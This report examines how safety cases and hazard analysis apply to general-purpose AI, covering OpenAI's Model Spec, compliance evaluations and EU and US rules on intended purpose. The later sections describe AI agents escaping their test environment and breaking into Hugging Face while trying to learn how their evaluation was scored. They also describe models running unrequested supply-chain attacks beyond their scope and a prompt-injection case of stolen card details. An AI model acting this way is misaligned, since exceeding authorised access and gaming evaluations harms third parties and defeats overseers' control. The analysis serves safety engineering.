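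In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that frontier AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Their main complaint is that these researchers tend to wait until a model is finished, look for dangerous behaviour, and argue that the model is safe if they find none. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

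Feakins and colleagues also object to defining hazards by the size of the harm. They ask whether giving an AI system the wrong goal, a well-known hazard, should count only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who would decide. They find structural faults too. For example, one published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyber-attacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

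To show what they want instead, they work through a basic risk assessment for a model that could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons:

1. **Analysis.** The ability comes from training data that includes the relevant science. The developer cannot remove all of this because there is too much data.
2. **Proposed solution.** The developer trains the model further on people's ratings of its answers, so that it learns to refuse harmful requests. This method is imperfect, so the model may need other guardrails.
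3. **Residual risk.** The developer trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers, which should reduce the number of harmful answers that still get through.

The "risk owner", the person or body responsible for the decision, may then accept the side effect that training on ratings makes the model more inclined to flatter its users.

This leaves a record of what the developer did and why, but it omits the hardest part, which is estimating how often harmful answers occur before and after each step. The risk owner accepts the flattery, but the example includes no decision on whether the remaining weapons risk is tolerable. Elsewhere, Feakins and colleagues mention that OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported reducing scheming from over 10% to under 1% by training a model to reason about rules. With a figure like that, a risk owner could at least debate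 whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

The three steps also don't include any users or task, which is surprising because the critics define safety as relative to a context. In their larger case study, they call weapons capabilities a "hazardous event", although an ability is not an event. The label "particular risk", which Habli helped to propose in the earlier paper, would fit better. So even York's own safety engineers start their analysis of severe harms from what the model can do.

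Buhl and colleagues wrote before this critique, but their paper replies to some of it. They use "operational context" to mean who can access the model and how, so a safety case can cover open-ended use by many people. Their main example is deployment, but they say developers could also use safety cases to decide whether to start training and to manage risk throughout a system's life. They add that a developer must justify its thresholds as well as show that it followed its own framework. They point out that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do. The objection that safety cases for AI depart from established practice is weaker if nobody has measured how well that practice works.

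These replies do not answer the complaint about timing, because the Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation, before any release decision. OpenAI has since moved towards the position of Feakins and colleagues. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access, a design decision that testing a finished model could not replace.

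### The harms that thresholds cover

Capability thresholds work well for finding a small number of severe hazards early, but poorly for finding most others. OpenAI acknowledges this narrow aim and tracks an ability closely only if the risk meets five criteria. The table applies these criteria to two examples, with illustrative entries.

| Criterion | A model helps a novice make a known biological weapon | The pharmacy's chatbot approves ibuprofen for a patient on a blood thinner |
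|---|---|---|
| There is a plausible path to severe harm | Yes | Not from a single answer |
| Tests can measure the ability | Yes, although imperfectly | Yes, for a given pharmacy |
| The harm is severe | Thousands could die | One patient could die |
| The harm is new | Yes, if the novice could not have done it in 2021 | No, people got bad advice before |
| The harm is immediate or beyond remedy | Yes | Not on a large scale, because the pharmacy can switch the chatbot off |

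Ordinary harms can add up to a severe total. The invented pharmacy's chatbot gave 1,000 dangerous answers a year. If 1 in 100 of them led to a death, 300 similar businesses would cause 3,000 deaths a year, which meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But no single answer would come near a threshold, and a test for weapons knowledge would not detect the problem. OpenAI notes that its other safety work deals with many harms below the threshold. The people doing that work would still need to know whether the chatbot can see a patient's other medicines.

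Manipulation is harder to place, because it depends on both the ability and the setting. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version does not. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, since the first version's Critical level had described content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their beliefs or interests. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped its own, and the EU code requires developers to assess the risk. A developer could run the same persuasion test under all three and get the same score, but whether that score called for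 safeguards would depend on which harms each document's drafters had chosen to include.

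## The view that a behaviour specification can serve as the intended function

A behaviour specification is a developer's published statement of how its model should behave across all uses. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as covering a wide range of situations. It applies to ordinary conversations, including those in which a chatbot might approve the wrong painkiller, a failure that OpenAI's capability thresholds do not cover. Anthropic has a similar document, a constitution for its Claude models.

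If such a document applies to every task, a general-purpose assistant arguably has a specified function, which is to behave as the specification requires, whatever the user wants done. The syringe pump's manufacturer specifies that the pump must deliver the drug at the set rate, and the nurse sets that rate at 5 millilitres an hour. Similarly, OpenAI can require a model to stay within limits that the user has agreed to, and leave the user to supply them.

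### What the specifications require

Much of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) concerns whose instructions a model should follow, which it ranks in five levels. Root rules, at the top, hold whatever anyone asks. The lower levels are, in order, OpenAI's system rules, the instructions of the company that built the app, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. In one example, a company has told the model to act as a maths tutor and give only hints, and a pupil tells it to ignore this and solve the problem. The correct response is a hint, because the company's instruction outranks the pupil's. An analyst could work this out without OpenAI having foreseen a tutoring app.

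On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation and does not equate it with literal obedience. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, when the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

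The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says OpenAI's values are still rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. This difference matters for hazard analysis because an analyst can ask what happens if a model breaks the rule against lying to an airline, but would find it much harder to say what counts as a deviation from good character. Character may still be the better guide where no rule applies, and OpenAI expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on broad dispositions.

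The idea that a general-purpose system needs a stated purpose also has support outside the two companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It divides the development of trustworthy systems into defining the system's purpose, building the system and checking that it works as specified, which is the conventional engineering order. It includes research on sycophancy, such as a model reinforcing a user's harmful beliefs, in the first stage. A model can do that during almost any task, so "purpose" here includes how a system treats people as well as what job it does.

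### Guidewords applied to one clause

HAZOP is a good test of whether a specification can serve as an intended function, because a HAZOP team cannot start without one. A suitable clause to test is the rule in OpenAI's 2025 text that an agent must act within a "scope of autonomy" that it shares with the user. The scope sets which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, when it must stop and ask, and when its authority ends. The agent may not exceed the scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

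According to Clubic, OpenAI kept this rule in October 2026, along with its example of an agent that books a business trip to London. The agent may spend up to $4,000 and has 24 hours to finish. A HAZOP team could take "the agent books the trip within the agreed scope" as the intended function. The entries below are illustrative and do not come from a published analysis.

| Guideword | Departure from the clause | What could follow | Possible control |
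|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent starts booking before the user has agreed any limits | The user pays for a trip on the wrong dates | The payment tool works only with a recorded scope |
| More | The agent spends $5,200 because the cheaper hotels are full | The user cannot pay another bill | The travel account declines anything above $4,000 in total |
| Less | The agent asks for approval of every trivial step | The user stops reading the requests and approves a costly mistake | The agent groups small decisions into one request |
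| As well as | The agent books the trip and also emails a client to move a meeting | The client learns confidential plans | The agent has no access to email for this task |
| Part of | The agent buys the flights but cannot find a hotel | The user has non-refundable tickets and nowhere to stay | The agent confirms a room before it buys flights |
| Other than | The agent follows instructions that a criminal hid on a hotel's web page | The criminal gets the user's card details | The agent never handles the card details |
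| Late | The agent keeps booking after the 24 hours end | The user, who has since booked by phone, pays twice | A timer outside the model ends its access |

The guidewords work here because the clause leads to definite values. A developer could go through most of the table before release, leaving the budget and deadline blank, and then build the controls. OpenAI suggests recording the scope with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time so that software can enforce it. But most of the controls are outside the model, and OpenAI says the Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product, so analysts would also need a description of the product.

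Other clauses are less suitable. "Act with care" sets no value against which to measure a deviation, so a team could disagree at length about what "too much care" means.

The specification also does not assign a severity to each deviation. In another of OpenAI's examples, which thezvi quotes, a user asks for a chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation shows that the user has a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask before adding a note about the allergy. It labels two responses as bad: placing the order without mentioning the allergy, and adding the note without asking. The first could kill the user, while the second tells a restaurant something private. An analyst needs a list of losses to see that the first deviation is far worse.

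### Tests of models against the specification

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how often OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. They selected 225 clauses and, with help from models, wrote 596 short conversations to test them. In one, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and the user asks for three to choose from. The model complies only if it replies with one haiku.

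GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. Compliance rates were 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Thinking therefore broke the specification in about 78 of the 596 conversations. Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the improvement over older models to changes in the Model Spec after OpenAI trained those older models.

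These figures show that models depart from the stated function fairly often, but an analyst could not use them as failure rates. Guo and Wolfe did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such requests occur, and they tested simple everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model. They also averaged fewer than three conversations per clause. If a model passes all three tests of a clause, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The model with the highest score also did the grading, which is a slight weakness.

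The published test does not cover agents at all, so it gives no evidence about the London trip. OpenAI measures that behaviour internally.

Guo and Wolfe got more accurate grades by adding a short note to each conversation that explained what compliance with the Model Spec meant there. In theory, the grader should need only the Model Spec to judge a response, so the text alone presumably left some room for interpretation.

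Some of that room is in the difficult cases. thezvi complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 have obvious answers, so they teach neither the model nor the reader what OpenAI wants when its values conflict. In a better example, a user who has told the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse later asks for a lava cake. The model should check once, then order the cake if the user confirms. thezvi thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly.

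OpenAI's answer is reasonable when the request is about cake. But if a user had asked for help to stop gambling, the same rule could lead the model to place a bet after one confirmation, and the model would have behaved exactly as specified.

### Harm from meeting the specification

Khlaaf objects to treating alignment as safety. Khlaaf considers alignment with human values a kind of system requirement, since it expresses what the people concerned want the system to do. Safety requirements come from a separate assessment of the harm the system could cause while doing it. Khlaaf thinks this assessment is necessary even if developers chose the values specifically to prevent harm.

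The scope rule itself can cause harm in this way. Suppose a hospital has an agent move its medication records to new software within 24 hours, and the time runs out when half have been moved. The agent stops, as the rule requires, and doctors on the night shift can see only some of their patients' drugs. A HAZOP limited to departures from the rule would not identify this hazard, because the agent followed the rule.

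To its credit, OpenAI anticipated part of this problem. It says an agent should prepare for a sudden shutdown, for example by making a backup, before doing anything irreversible. But someone had to look for the harm that stopping could cause before they could write this precaution.

One reply to Khlaaf draws on ISO 21448, under which carmakers examine the intended function itself for hazards and change it if necessary. A model developer could do the same with each clause of its behaviour specification. Analysts would ask who could get hurt if the model followed the clause exactly, and the developer would rewrite the clause if the possible harm was serious enough.

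They would have to repeat this when the specification changed. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, as thezvi points out, so a user can now explicitly override it. A user who does so may be accepting a risk to their own files, but side effects also include emails to other people and changes to shared documents. An analyst should consider how the override could harm people who never agreed to it. The remaining root rules would still prevent some of that harm.

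Khlaaf is right that a developer cannot infer safety from compliance, but that objection does not rule out starting from the specification. The harder problem with the ISO 21448 reply is that engineers can describe the roads and weather against which they examine a car's function, but OpenAI's analysts cannot fully describe the situations in which a model will be used. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has information about the user's full situation, what the user will do with its output or what safeguards exist elsewhere. The analysts don't have this information in advance either, so they would have to invent situations in which to examine each clause, and they would miss some.

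### Intentions that developers cannot fully write down

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a trained model will differ from what its developer intended for two reasons. The developer cannot perfectly translate an aim such as satisfying human preferences into the mathematical objective used in training, and the trained model will not perfectly satisfy even that objective.

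The shortfall against the objective is a sum of three errors:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every possible function. Estimation error arises because the developer trains the model on a finite sample rather than on every input it will receive. For example, a vision model trained mostly on images of insects on leaves may fail to recognise an insect against another background. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best settings. None of the three errors can be negative, so the model satisfies its objective only if all three are zero, which Maier and colleagues say never happens in practice.

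Maier and colleagues then apply Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimises hard enough for it. A small difference between the objective and the developer's intention may do little harm at first. With enough optimisation, the model could keep improving on the objective while meeting the intention less well, and nobody can predict at what point that would start. They conclude that developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose systems.

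The three errors are a weak objection to using a specification in hazard analysis. No pump delivers exactly 5 millilitres an hour either, and HAZOP exists because systems depart from what their designers intended. The sum shows that the total error is above zero, but not that it is large enough to hurt anyone. However, a manufacturer can measure a pump's error and state a tolerance, while nobody has a comparable figure for a model's compliance with a clause across all its uses.

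The difficulty of stating the intention is more serious, because analysts who compare behaviour with a text will overlook whatever the text omits. SMIRK's requirements, for example, excluded anyone sitting or lying in the road. Maier and colleagues are writing about a mathematical objective, however, and a developer can put more of its intention into 100 pages of ordinary language than into a formula. The developer still has to turn those pages into something that training can reward.

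OpenAI concedes much of this. It does not claim to be able to write down everything that matters, and it compares the Model Spec to a constitution that needs case law to settle what its drafters did not foresee. It also accepts that a model can give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. An incomplete specification still helps analysts find hazards, as an incomplete definition of a pedestrian did, but they cannot use it to show that they have found them all.

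### Agents that left their tasks

The clause about scope met a severe test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, having left their test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to a highly capable research model OpenAI had built for internal use, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. The warning signs began in May, when agents started communicating with one another in ways OpenAI had not expected. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or contact between agents in many of the environments where it trained its new research models.

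METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation in August 2026. In METR's view, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. This fits the concern of Maier and colleagues, because the agents focused on the measure of success instead of the task it was meant to measure.

However, the incident also supports the use of a specification. The model had no customers and no declared use, but its agents had a task and a boundary. When they crossed the boundary, people could recognise what had gone wrong without knowing the model's eventual purpose.

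The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured something similar in simulation. As The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters for dangerous requests and answers) switched off. In some runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on. Nobody had requested it, and its targets were outside the task's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did this less often.

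The order of the two models was reversed in OpenAI's own test, described in the previous section, where Sol often tried to attack the surrounding systems and Astra never did. The results need not conflict, because the tasks were different and OpenAI counted attempts while AISI counted completed attacks. Sol may have tried more often in AISI's test than it succeeded. But a developer that had relied on OpenAI's test alone would have rated this hazard as very unlikely for Astra.

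AISI's results do not show how often a deployed product would do this, because the classifiers were off and everything was simulated. But the simulation does little to excuse the model's behaviour, because a root rule that OpenAI kept in October 2026 requires a model to treat its side effects as real, even if it seems to be in a test, unless somebody explicitly tells it otherwise.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI did not need a list of customers' uses to make that decision, which is fairly good evidence that a clause of this kind can support a safety decision at release.

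### Whether a stated scope can bound an analysis

A stated scope would be useless to an analyst if the analysis covered only what the agent may do, because these cases show that an agent sometimes does something else. Analysts who examined only authorised bookings would never consider that the travel agent might read the user's email, and analysts who assumed that OpenAI's test environment would contain the agent would never have considered Hugging Face.

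Analysts can instead use the scope to define a hazard. "The agent is acting on a system that its user has not authorised" is a state that can lead to harm in some circumstances, whatever the agent's task. Analysts can put this state at the top of a fault tree and look for causes, such as a vague instruction, a hidden command on a web page or a model that optimises for its score. They can also work forwards, assuming that the agent has already left its scope and asking what it could reach, much as aircraft engineers assume that an engine has burst and trace where the fragments could go.

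The agent's access, rather than its instructions, then limits the analysis. For the London trip, the agent can use the travel account, the browser and anything else the user has connected. If the account cannot pay out more than $4,000, the agent cannot overspend through it, however badly it behaves.

Barriers can fail as well, so they belong in the fault tree. Suppose an agent tries to leave its scope in 1 run out of 100, and the barrier around it fails against 1 attempt in 1,000. These are invented figures. If the two events are independent, an agent gets out in 1 run out of 100,000:

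0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

A developer with 10 million runs a year would have about 100 escapes. But a capable agent may search for weaknesses in the barrier, and agents that can communicate may share what they find. Once one agent found a reliable way out, the barrier could fail against every later attempt, and the escape rate would rise towards 1 run in 100 until somebody noticed and repaired the barrier. The unexpected contact between OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face incident makes this common cause failure a practical concern. Analysts would therefore have to treat contact between agents as a hazard too, and work out how quickly staff could detect an escape and cut the connection.

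A developer can draw this map of access for its own test environment, but a hospital that gives an agent a laptop, an email account and the password to the hospital's records would have to map that access itself. The hospital would need to know what it had connected to the agent, but would not need to predict every task its staff might assign.

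## Whether a provider's declaration settles the intended use

A supplier's terms may forbid medical use of an agent that a hospital has connected to its records. If those terms settled the agent's intended use, any developer could give a general-purpose model a purpose by writing one down, and analysts could start a hazard analysis from that statement, as they do for a syringe pump.

EU and US law both treat a supplier's statements as evidence of what a product is for, but neither lets a supplier rely on a disclaimer that the rest of its conduct contradicts.

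### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", which develops a system and supplies it under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation or person that uses the system professionally. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse much as ISO does, but also includes misuse resulting from interaction with other systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with this year's changes, retains both definitions.

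The intended purpose largely decides whether a system is "high-risk", the category with the heaviest safety duties. A system can qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under the laws in the Act's Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It can also qualify if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants and scoring people's credit.

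Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to do something close to a hazard analysis:

1. Identify the known and foreseeable risks when people use the system for its intended purpose.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any further risks that emerge from monitoring after release.
4. Adopt measures against the risks.

The first step, identifying risks, mentions only the intended purpose, while the second, estimating them, adds misuse. A provider can't estimate a risk it has not identified, so in practice it has to look for misuse from the start. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that are set in advance and suit the intended purpose.

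These duties apply only to high-risk systems, so excluding a use can remove the provider's duty to analyse it, even if people still use the system that way. Suppose a provider rules out recruitment in all its materials, and this keeps its chatbot out of the high-risk category. If an employer then uses the chatbot to rank applicants, that misuse is foreseeable, but Article 9 does not require the provider to analyse it.

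The Act defines general-purpose AI differently, by what the technology can do. A general-purpose model can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its provider places it on the market. A general-purpose system is built on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. A provider therefore can't avoid either definition just by naming a single purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the EU's Code of Practice helps them meet.

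The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, blames the postponement partly on late technical standards and gives these dates:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most of the Act | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans added by the Omnibus | 2 December 2026 |
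| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

### Broad purposes and exclusions in the terms

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the most direct official answer on disclaimers. If a provider presents a system as useful in a wide range of contexts, and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, and the system will count as high-risk. This applies in particular where the system's abilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

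An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough to rule out a use if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. For instance, a company that advertises an assistant for "everything your HR team does" could not rely on small print that forbids screening applicants.

Under the draft, a system's capabilities can help determine its intended purpose, although Article 3(12) does not mention them. The same foreseeable use can be part of the intended purpose if the provider does not mention it, or misuse if the provider consistently excludes it. This gives providers an incentive to state which uses they exclude, which is sensible because they are better placed than their customers to describe the system's limits.

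The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that sixteen arbitration bodies warned in the consultation, which closed on 23 July, that the guidelines could put duties on the wrong actors.

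The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that users of a tool such as ChatGPT define its intended purpose, in the regulatory sense, by choosing the specific use. That fairly describes how people use chatbots, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use intended "by the provider". It also fits poorly with the draft guidelines, under which a provider that markets a system for everything intends the high-risk uses too.

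DLA Piper's reading works better where a user changes the purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer or other third party takes on a provider's duties if it modifies the intended purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that adapted a general writing assistant to rank applicants could therefore become a provider. This makes sense for hazard analysis because the employer knows who the applicants are and what happens to those it rejects. But the rule only covers systems that were not already high-risk. If the original provider had marketed the assistant for recruitment, that provider would have had the duties from the start.

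CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to identify. That makes it harder to tell when somebody has changed the purpose. An employee might ask an assistant to summarise ten applications, then to list each applicant's weaknesses, then to suggest whom to interview. The employer might not notice when it had started using the system for recruitment.

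Article 25 also has a side effect that could make the employer's analysis worse. The original provider normally has to cooperate with the new one and give it the information it needs. In the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An exclusion could therefore leave the employer without the developer's knowledge of the model's weaknesses, such as the kinds of document on which it becomes unreliable.

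The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity, so a patient who asks a chatbot a question at home has no risk-management duties. If the provider's exclusion of that use is valid, the Act requires nobody to analyse it as high-risk.

### Which authority is responsible

Article 75, on supervision, originally covered possible uses as well as declared ones. Its second paragraph, in the version reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*, applied to general-purpose systems that deployers could use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If national authorities had sufficient reason to think that such a system broke the rules, they had to cooperate with the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, in evaluating it.

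The Omnibus gave the AI Office a larger role. According to RGPD's *Article 75 Market surveillance and control of AI systems and mutual assistance*, the office now has exclusive responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group develops both. There are exceptions, including systems related to products under Annex I.

A company that runs a chatbot on its own model would therefore normally answer to the AI Office, but a chatbot that counted as a medical device would fall under the exception. The authorities might have to decide what the chatbot is for before they knew which of them had jurisdiction.

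### Whether the concept fits general-purpose systems

Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's drafters took the idea of intended purpose from product safety law, where it works well. They give the example of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer must follow one standard if it sells the fabric for roads and another if it sells it for dams. They also describe a French court case in which the sale of a pony was cancelled six months after the purchase because the pony was two centimetres over the height limit for the competitions the buyer had bought it for. The pony was unfit for that purpose, although it was otherwise a good pony.

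The drafters of the EU AI Act had in mind software with a narrow job, such as predicting whether an offender will reoffend. The purpose of such software can determine the accuracy required, the tests and how long the provider keeps its logs. But OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model without a single intended purpose, in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the Act. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI only after ChatGPT became popular. Boine and Rolnick compare adding these rules to fitting a square peg into a round hole. They also reject the assumption that a system can do harm only in a high-stakes setting.

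This criticism was of a June 2023 draft of the EU AI Act. The final Act partly addresses it by regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities. It also drops the draft's sentence allowing testing to go no further than the intended purpose required. But the rules for high-risk systems still depend on the intended purpose.

One possible reply is that a manufacturer that wants to sell its geotextile for both roads and dams can test it against both standards. Under the Commission's draft, a provider that markets a model for everything would in effect have to do the same. Testing against two standards is manageable, but a provider whose system was suitable for every use in Annex III would need separate thresholds for marking exams, screening applicants and scoring credit. Treating a broad purpose as high-risk determines which duties apply, but doesn't give the provider a definite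 value to test against.

One could try to split a general purpose into a list of tasks and set a value for each. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model refers to "distinct tasks" but gives no rule for counting them. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, compared four ways of deciding whether a system has a fixed purpose:

| Approach | What it asks | Main difficulty |
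|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many tasks on an official list can the system do? | Somebody has to write the list and keep it current |
| Performance | How many tasks can it do well? | Regulators must choose tests and pass marks |
| Adaptability | How easily can it learn new tasks? | Some systems without a fixed purpose may not adapt this way |
| Emergence | Do new abilities appear as developers scale it up? | Nobody can reliably identify these abilities in advance |

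Counting tasks is difficult because the total depends on how finely the work is divided. O\*NET, a US database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements but only about 300 broader work activities. In the longer list, "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them are separate tasks. A developer could also design a system to stay just below whatever number of tasks triggered the rules.

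Neither of O\*NET's lists would quite suit hazard analysis. The broad list could put the hospital's discharge letters and the pharmacy's chatbot under the same activity, although their users and controls differ. The long list might separate them but would also produce thousands of entries whose hazards are nearly the same.

Whether a declaration can work depends more on how adaptable the system is. Uuk and colleagues mention AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Its makers had limited the model to one purpose, but because players could type anything, they found prompts that got it to do other things. A regulator reading only the game's description would have found a clear purpose, but an analyst relying on that description would have missed most of what people could do with the game.

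### Rules that look past the declared purpose

The Omnibus added a ban that does not depend on the provider's declaration. It covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. A provider also breaks the ban if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes.

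The recitals (the explanatory part) of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mention possible safeguards such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Under the recitals, providers should also take account of attempts to get round these measures. A clause in the terms of service would not be enough by itself.

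This rule starts from the harm to a person shown in a fake nude, a loss missing from the list in the text-to-image study described earlier. A provider subject to the new ban has to consider that person whatever it says its image generator is for. But lawmakers could write the rule only because they already knew about this harm, so the rule does not help with harms that nobody has noticed.

The Omnibus also combined purpose with consequences in its revised definition of a safety component. A component counts if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger people's health and safety. A provider of hospital scheduling software could not avoid the definition by calling the software an efficiency tool if its failure could delay urgent treatment.

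### Objective evidence in US medical device law

In the United States, a product is a medical device if, among other things, its supplier intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule for establishing that intent, 21 CFR 801.4, refers to the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of this intent can include their claims and advertising, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it.

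The FDA can also consider a supplier's knowledge that people are using a product for something its label and advertising do not mention. But if the FDA has already authorised a device for one use, the supplier's knowledge that doctors use it for another is not enough by itself to prove that the supplier intends the second use. This limit protects ordinary medical practice, in which doctors often use products in ways the label does not cover. It would not obviously apply to a general chatbot that the FDA has never authorised as a device.

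US law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. Among other conditions, the software must support a health professional and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The hospital's doctors could check a suggestion against the patient's notes, but software that advises patients at home falls outside this exclusion because they are not health professionals.

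A language model may also produce output that the exclusion does not cover, whatever its instructions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 with prompts based on the FDA's criteria for software that is not a device. Both models still gave device-like advice in some scenarios, including medical emergencies, where there may be no time to review the reasoning. These models are old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but the study is a good reason to test whether an exclusion works before relying on it.

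### One medical question under both regimes

Suppose a general chatbot's terms prohibit medical use. A woman who takes a blood thinner asks it whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. The chatbot says yes, she takes it, and she has a serious bleed. Whether the provider intended this use depends on what the provider did besides writing those terms.

| The provider's conduct | Under the Commission's draft | Under the US rule |
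|---|---|---|
| Every document excludes medical use, and the chatbot sends such questions to a pharmacist but failed this time | Medical advice is probably outside the intended purpose | There is little evidence of medical intent |
| The terms exclude medical use, but an advertisement shows a man asking about his painkillers | The exclusion is probably ineffective | The advertisement is evidence of medical intent |
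| The documents exclude medical use, but the provider knows that many people ask and lets the chatbot answer | The result is unclear | The knowledge and the design are evidence, but may not be enough |

The last row is the hardest to settle. A provider could argue that all its materials are consistent, as the Commission's draft requires. A regulator could reply that a product which answers medical questions fluently, under a slogan such as "ask anything", effectively provides for medical use. The draft refers to examples and product positioning but does not say whether a chatbot's own answers count. Under the US rule, the FDA can consider the design more directly, but it would still have to show that designing a product to answer all sorts of questions is evidence of an intention to treat disease.

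A finding of medical purpose would not by itself determine how the chatbot was regulated. In the EU, it would be high-risk by the product route only if it was a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that device needed third-party assessment. In the US, the FDA would still have to decide how to regulate it. The woman's claim for compensation would be a separate matter under both systems. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, for example, covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires courts to consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it was defective, so a provider could be liable for compensation even if its account of the intended purpose was accepted.

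### What an exclusion does for liability and for hazards

A provider's declaration can do a lot to allocate responsibility. Clearly and consistently excluding a use may keep a system out of the high-risk category, move duties to a company that changes the purpose, and weaken the evidence that the provider intended a medical device. It can also warn careful customers. These effects are legitimate because a supplier should not have to answer for every odd use of its product.

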